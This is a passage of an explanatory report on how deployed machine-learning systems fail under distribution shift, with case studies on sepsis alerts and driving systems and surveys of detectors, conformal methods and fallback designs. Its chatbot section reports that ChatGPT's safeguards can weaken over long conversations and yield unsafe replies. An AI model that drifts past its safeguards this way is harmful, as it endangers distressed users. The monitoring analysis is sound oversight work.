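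COVID-19 brought a much faster change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. The missing patients can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the number of daily alerts would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. Instead, it rose to 1,363.

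The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the alerts as spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The 24-hospital study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, so its conclusion is more cautious. Many COVID-19 patients were in danger, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct but of little use to overworked staff.

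In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a large set of decision trees and lets hospitals tune it on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With alert thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

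The right threshold varied widely between hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's setting. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 organisations still used the original version instead of the new one.

The second version also looks weaker when researchers judge every score instead of each patient's highest one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested an untuned copy at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by individual score, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses and doctors, like Waymo's remote workers, can answer only so many requests, so hospitals often mute further alerts for a while. When the researchers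 simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

### Chatbot safeguards in long conversations

In an August 2025 blog post about users in distress, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Here the input shifts away from short exchanges as the conversation grows.

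OpenAI's post described a gradual weakening of the safeguards but included no curve showing it. Even if the safeguards didn't weaken at all, a longer conversation would be more likely to contain an unsafe reply, just as a longer puzzle gives a model more chances to make a mistake. OpenAI's claim is stronger because it implies that a late reply is more likely to be unsafe than an early one. Testing this would require measuring the hazard rate (the chance that the next reply is unsafe if none has been so far) at different points in comparable conversations.

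Some of the loss may come from the length of the conversation, as with the long documents described earlier, and some from its content. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors after reading their own earlier errors. For the same reason, a model that has already given a slightly unsafe answer might be more likely to give another, although the experiment tested addition rather than safeguards.

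In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, a fallback that works only if the system detects the danger. In October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. A single figure can't show whether reliability falls steadily as conversations get longer or drops suddenly after a certain length. Its meaning also depends on whether it counts single replies or whole conversations.

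### Which failures were sudden?

| Failure | How it developed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's backlog | Suddenly, during the power cut | Stopped cars and delayed replies |
| Tesla crashes | Suddenly for the driver, unknown for the cameras | A very late alert or the crash itself |
| Sepsis model's low accuracy | Probably present from the start | An outside study published in 2021 |
| Sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | Over about four weeks | Complaints from nurses |
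| Chatbot safeguards | Gradually, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI's public statement |

A lasting problem can look sudden when it is discovered late. Hospitals that trusted Epic's figures learned in 2021 that the model's AUROC might be 0.63 instead of about 0.8, but its performance had not dropped when they found out. The public also learned of the weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards all at once, whereas OpenAI wrote that it had learned of it over time.

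Infrequent measurement can also make a real but gradual change look abrupt. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with sepsis alerts was 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case, then 11%, 15%, 21%, 23% and 23% in the following weeks. Checks in only the first and last of these weeks would have shown a jump from 9% to 23%. Weekly checks showed a gradual rise that left some time to respond, and the Michigan hospital paused its alerts while the share was still rising or had just levelled off.

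Operators can count how often a system flags something for human attention without knowing any correct answers. That count changed in both Waymo's backlog and the surge in sepsis alerts, but it would not have exposed the sepsis model's original weakness. In the eight weeks before COVID-19 reached the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts stayed between 9% and 10%, which would have suggested that the model was working well.

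## Detecting the shift and handing over in time

Like counts of alerts, other alarms catch some failures and miss others, so operators need to know how each kind performs under shift. Researchers have tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs, confidence thresholds, accuracy estimates that need no labels, and conformal methods, which set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

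An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Engineers might set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes many such scores. The simplest uses the highest probability the network assigns to any class, and treats an input as unfamiliar when that probability is low. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

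No detector can work for every shift. If two sources can produce the same input, no rule can determine which one produced it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two sources never overlap, because the training data contain no unfamiliar examples and the possible ones are too diverse. They also found conditions that make it possible, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a detector for cases where a fixed minimum distance separates the two sources. Gradual shifts are harder because they begin with inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

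Very distant inputs can also cause trouble for uncertainty thresholds. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the proof by Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network's confidence can rise far from its training data. It shows that, under mild conditions, a classifier's uncertainty approaches a fixed level as one feature of the input grows without limit. Averaging several networks doesn't prevent this. Beyond some point, a threshold on uncertainty can't distinguish a distant input from a much more distant one.

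Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things. A network may be uncertain about a blurred picture of a familiar animal but confident about a picture of an unknown object. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove this mismatch.

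Operators usually care less about whether an input is unfamiliar than about whether the network will get it wrong. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They used TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that are trained on millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions on a new table without retraining. They ran the test on 14 datasets, including medical records, bank data and features taken from images and text, and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points.

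Their own detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on a small labelled set of familiar cases while changing its answers on a new, unlabelled batch. These aims conflict if the new batch is also familiar, because changing the answers on that batch disrupts the network's performance on the labelled cases. If the batch is unfamiliar, the conflict is weaker and the network ends up with a lower loss on the labelled cases. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is lower than in nearly all trial runs on familiar batches.

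The table averages the published results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

| Detector | Harmful shifts flagged | Harmless shifts correctly ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 95% | 45% |
| Statistical comparison of whole batches (MMD) | 94% | 17% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

All the thresholds allowed about 5% false alarms when nothing had changed, but harmless shifts set off most of these detectors about half the time or more. On these averages, CALD with TabICL was only modestly better than using the highest probability. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for this comparison using data that included known shifts, although a fixed rate gave similar average detection. Some of the false alarms might be useful, because three of the shifts counted as harmless lowered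 accuracy by 3 to 4.5 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no detector that uses only inputs can track harm perfectly. Suppose a credit model makes all its errors on self-employed applicants, who are a tenth of the total. If the employed applicants become much younger and move to other regions, the inputs change a lot but accuracy stays the same. If the self-employed share rises to a quarter, the inputs may change much less, but the error rate becomes 2.5 times as high.

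Some harmful shifts don't change the inputs at all. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of correct labels becoming random for a fixed share of cases. COVID-19 caused a less extreme shift of this kind by changing what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. A detector that monitors only the inputs can't detect a change in how they relate to the correct labels.

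### Thresholds on confidence

A confidence alarm predicts errors from the network's highest probability. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compared it with a more elaborate consistency score. This method alters each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, then combines how often the network's answer stays the same with how little its confidence changes.

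They chose the alarm thresholds on some kinds of image corruption and tested them on others, which is close to what an operator faces. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of shifted cases that the alarm flags and the share of unshifted cases that it does not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Alarm based on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.94 |
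| Gap between the two highest scores | 0.91 |
| How often the answer stays the same | 0.76 |
| Consistency score | 0.72 |

The consistency score did worse, although it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. A mild change can flip an answer only if the two highest class scores are close, and the original output already shows whether they are. Among clean images with similar gaps between the class scores, how far those scores moved hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515).

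Consistency was more useful under noise, which left the networks' average confidence 38 points above their accuracy. On noisy inputs, whether an answer stayed the same after blurring separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap between scores. But to benefit from this, engineers would have to know in advance to expect noise. When Kalita and Singh trained a combination of confidence and consistency on other families of corruption and tested it on noise, consistency raised the AUROC by only 0.002.

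When real shifts are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its balanced accuracy is 0.94. Suppose it misclassifies 6% of checks on shifted data and 6% on unshifted data, and one check in a thousand takes place during a real shift. It will then raise about 64 false alarms for every correct one.

Confidence alarms fail badly against deliberate attacks. Kalita and Singh found that the network's highest probability separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37 when colour values could change by up to 2/255, and 0.02 at 8/255. Values below 0.5 mean that attacked images usually got higher confidence than clean ones. The consistency score did much better, at 0.83 and 0.73. An attacker who knew about the score could evade it, but when attacks put the most weight on evasion, only 6% to 9% of them still changed the network's answer.

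### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who has plenty of new inputs but no correct answers can still estimate accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labelled data from the training source to find the confidence level that a share of inputs equal to the accuracy exceeds:

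share of familiar inputs with confidence above *t* = accuracy on familiar inputs

estimated accuracy on new inputs = share of new inputs with confidence above *t*

For example, if a network gets 900 of 1,000 familiar inputs right, the threshold *t* is set so that 900 of them have confidence above it. If 780 of 1,000 new inputs have confidence above *t*, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Confidence doesn't need to equal the chance of being right, as long as the share of inputs above *t* still matches the accuracy after the shift.

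The table compares two estimates of accuracy, ATC and average confidence, by their average difference from the true accuracy in percentage points. Both are computed after temperature scaling.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
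| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The new subgroups, such as a breed of dog missing from the training data, belong to classes the network was trained on. ATC was still better than the alternatives on these subgroups, but an error of 11 to 18 points is too large for most monitoring.

The result also depends on which measure of confidence ATC uses. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on heart images from the two rarest classes. ATC was off by 3.2 points when it used the highest probability and by 18.8 points when it used energy, another common score.

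Garg and colleagues proved that accuracy can't be determined from unlabelled inputs without assumptions about how the data shifted. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever a blood test is positive. In the original data, half the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so 60% of tests are positive and 80% of diagnoses are correct. Later, 80% of tests are positive. This could be because more patients are ill and the test works as before, in which case about 87% of diagnoses are correct. It could also be because the test is now positive for 70% of healthy patients, with nothing else changed, in which case 60% of diagnoses are correct.

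- If the illness has become more common but the test responds to ill and healthy patients as before, 83% of patients are now ill and accuracy has risen to 87%.
- If a positive or negative result still implies the same chance of illness as before, accuracy has fallen to 77.5%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these data must be wrong in at least one. Collecting more test results won't help, but labelling a sample of the new patients would show which case applies.

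### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied them to medical summaries written by a language model. Another model scores how well the source supports each sentence of the summary, and CARE flags the low-scoring ones for a clinician to check. To keep the chance of missing an invented claim in a document below a target α, it chooses the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

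(*n* × *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of labelled documents and *R* is the share of them with at least one unflagged invention. With 350 documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 may contain a miss. The guarantee holds on average if new documents come from the same source as the labelled ones.

CARE also flags important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out, again with a target of missing at most 15% of them. Bedi and colleagues moved these thresholds between five datasets, including doctor–patient conversations, radiology reports and scientific articles. The average share of missed omissions stayed within the target in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other.

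This success owes much to a wide safety margin, since the thresholds missed only 2% to 10% of omissions on their original datasets. The margin was smaller for invented claims. When the researchers set that threshold on short hospital records and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of documents contained a miss, compared with 12.7% when they mixed the lengths. Longer summaries give a model more chances to invent something. The tests treated GPT-5's labels as correct, so its mistakes could affect the results.

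Other conformal methods became more conservative under shift, which made them less useful. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that labels an image automatically only if confidence is high enough. As changes in brightness became more severe, the share of wrong labels stayed fairly stable, but the method accepted fewer of the correct ones. Kalita and Singh used a conformal rule to certify images for which the model's answer should stay the same under mild changes. The rule certified 0.1% to 3.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.02% to 0.8% of corrupted ones, and the answer did not change for any of the certified corrupted images. A shift that leaves the model highly confident could instead make such methods less conservative.

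A method can also meet its guarantee on average while failing for one group. A hospital might want a method to be right 90% of the time for every disease, not just overall. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that unlabelled patient data can't establish this after an unrestricted shift, because it doesn't show which patients have which disease.

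### How the shape of the decline affects monitoring

Since alarms without labels can fail, operators also need to check some answers. The number of checks depends mostly on the size of the drop they want to detect. To compare accuracy *p*₁ before a change with accuracy *p*₂ after it, the number of labelled cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

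The factor 7.85 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 94% to 92% takes about 2,550 cases per group. One of the noisy-digit networks fell from 94.1% to 78.7% between two neighbouring noise levels, and detecting a drop of that size takes about 74 cases per group.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and people check 50 of them at random. The small drop takes 51 days to confirm, during which the system makes about 10,200 extra errors. The large drop takes a day and a half to confirm and causes about 2,300. A gradual decline does less harm per case but can do more in total because it goes unnoticed for longer. When a single error can be catastrophic, as in driving, an abrupt drop is worse because a crash can happen before anyone detects the drop.

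Catching a slow decline therefore requires continued labelling of a random sample, because checking only the cases an alarm has flagged would miss confident errors. ATC can't replace this sample, since an estimate that is typically off by three or four points won't reveal a two-point drop. It could still give an early sign of a 15-point drop if the shift resembles those on which it has worked.

For networks that fail abruptly, it is safer to set a handover limit in advance on something the system can measure, such as image noise, visibility or document length. Before release, engineers can measure how performance changes with that quantity and set the limit well short of the drop. They need to test the whole range up to the limit, because some networks did worse at moderate rotations than at large ones. They also need to retest after each update, since two networks can fail at quite different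 severities. A limit on one kind of noise may not protect against another that looks much the same.

In the car industry, a driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A stated limit helps only if the car can detect when it has crossed that limit. For example, a rule against driving in dense fog depends on a sensor that can detect dense fog, preferably one separate from the driving camera, because fog obscures the camera's view.

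### What takes over

The simplest fallback is to abstain and pass the case to a person. Kang and colleagues' reward calculation shows how confident a model should be before it answers, but not how often it will abstain. In the medical test, rejecting every summary whose average support score was too low kept the risk of releasing an invented claim near 15%, but 28% to 79% of the summaries were rejected, including many that contained no invention. Flagging 8% to 24% of individual sentences met the same target. Omissions took more work to control. For long documents, clinicians would have had to review 62% to 72% of the source sentences, which saves little work over reading them all.

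People also have to act on the warnings they receive. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews. With CARE, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software pointed out rose from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer. But the clinicians corrected invented sentences about as often when CARE had not flagged them (58%) as when it had (51%).

A driverless car can't wait long for a person to take over, so its fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or slowing to a stop in its lane. The safest manoeuvre depends on the situation. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous just after a bend on a motorway, and it can block traffic across a city if a whole fleet does it at once.

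The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, gives the fallback a stronger guarantee. It has three parts:

- A complex controller, which could be a neural network, normally runs the system.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it can keep the system safe from a known set of states.
- A decision module checks the state many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the system can leave that set.

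Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller only brakes, at 7 metres per second squared. Once braking, the car needs 55 metres to stop. If checking the distance and applying the brakes takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 8 metres, so the module must switch while the obstacle is still at least 63 metres away. The human driver in the earlier example, who took 1.5 seconds to react, needed 97 metres.

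The proof holds however the neural network behaves, whether it fails gradually, suddenly or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, because the module uses the car's distance and speed, not the network's confidence. But the module needs correct measurements. If it relies on another network to detect the obstacle, fog can make both controllers fail. The method also requires a simple controller that is known to be safe, which exists for braking but not for tasks such as summarising a medical record.

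### Is there enough time?

A handover works only if

warning time > detection time + handover time

Warning time runs from the first measurable sign of trouble to the first unacceptable error. In that time, the alarm must detect the sign (detection time) and the fallback must take control (handover time). The Tesla alerts that came immediately before a crash left too little time for the handover, however accurate they were.

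The condition also shows where to put an operating limit. If severity rises at a steady rate and the network fails at a known severity, then

limit < failure severity − rate × (detection time + handover time)

Suppose a driving network fails at a fog severity of 5, detection takes 2 seconds and a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. If severity rises by 0.1 per second, it rises by 1.2 in those 12 seconds, so the limit that triggers the handover has to be below 3.8. If the car enters a fog bank and severity rises by 1 per second, it rises by 12 in the same time, so no limit would leave the driver enough time. An automatic fallback that takes control in 0.3 seconds would still work with a limit below 2.7. Without such a fallback, the car shouldn't drive itself where fog can appear that suddenly.

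Alarms that need a batch of inputs can take a long time to go off when inputs arrive slowly. CALD examined 128 cases at a time in the tests. A clinic that sees ten patients a day would need almost two weeks to fill a batch. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would fill one in about four seconds, but consecutive pictures are so alike that the batch would contain much less evidence than 128 separate cases.

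A gradual decline can also fail the condition. Suppose accuracy falls from 94% by one point a month and the operator considers anything below 90% unacceptable, which leaves four months to act. Accuracy reaches 92% after two months, and collecting 2,550 labels at 50 a day takes another 51 days, which leaves about ten days to bring in a replacement. The real delay would be somewhat shorter because accuracy keeps falling while the labels are collected. Checking 100 cases a day would give the operator almost four more weeks.

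Some failures come without warning. The weather networks that had never trained on strong storms produced plausible forecasts that agreed with each other, and the CoinRun agents ran past the coin as skilfully as ever. In such cases, the fallback has to take effect before the error does harm, for example by comparing every storm forecast with a physics-based model or by requiring a person to approve any action that can't be undone.
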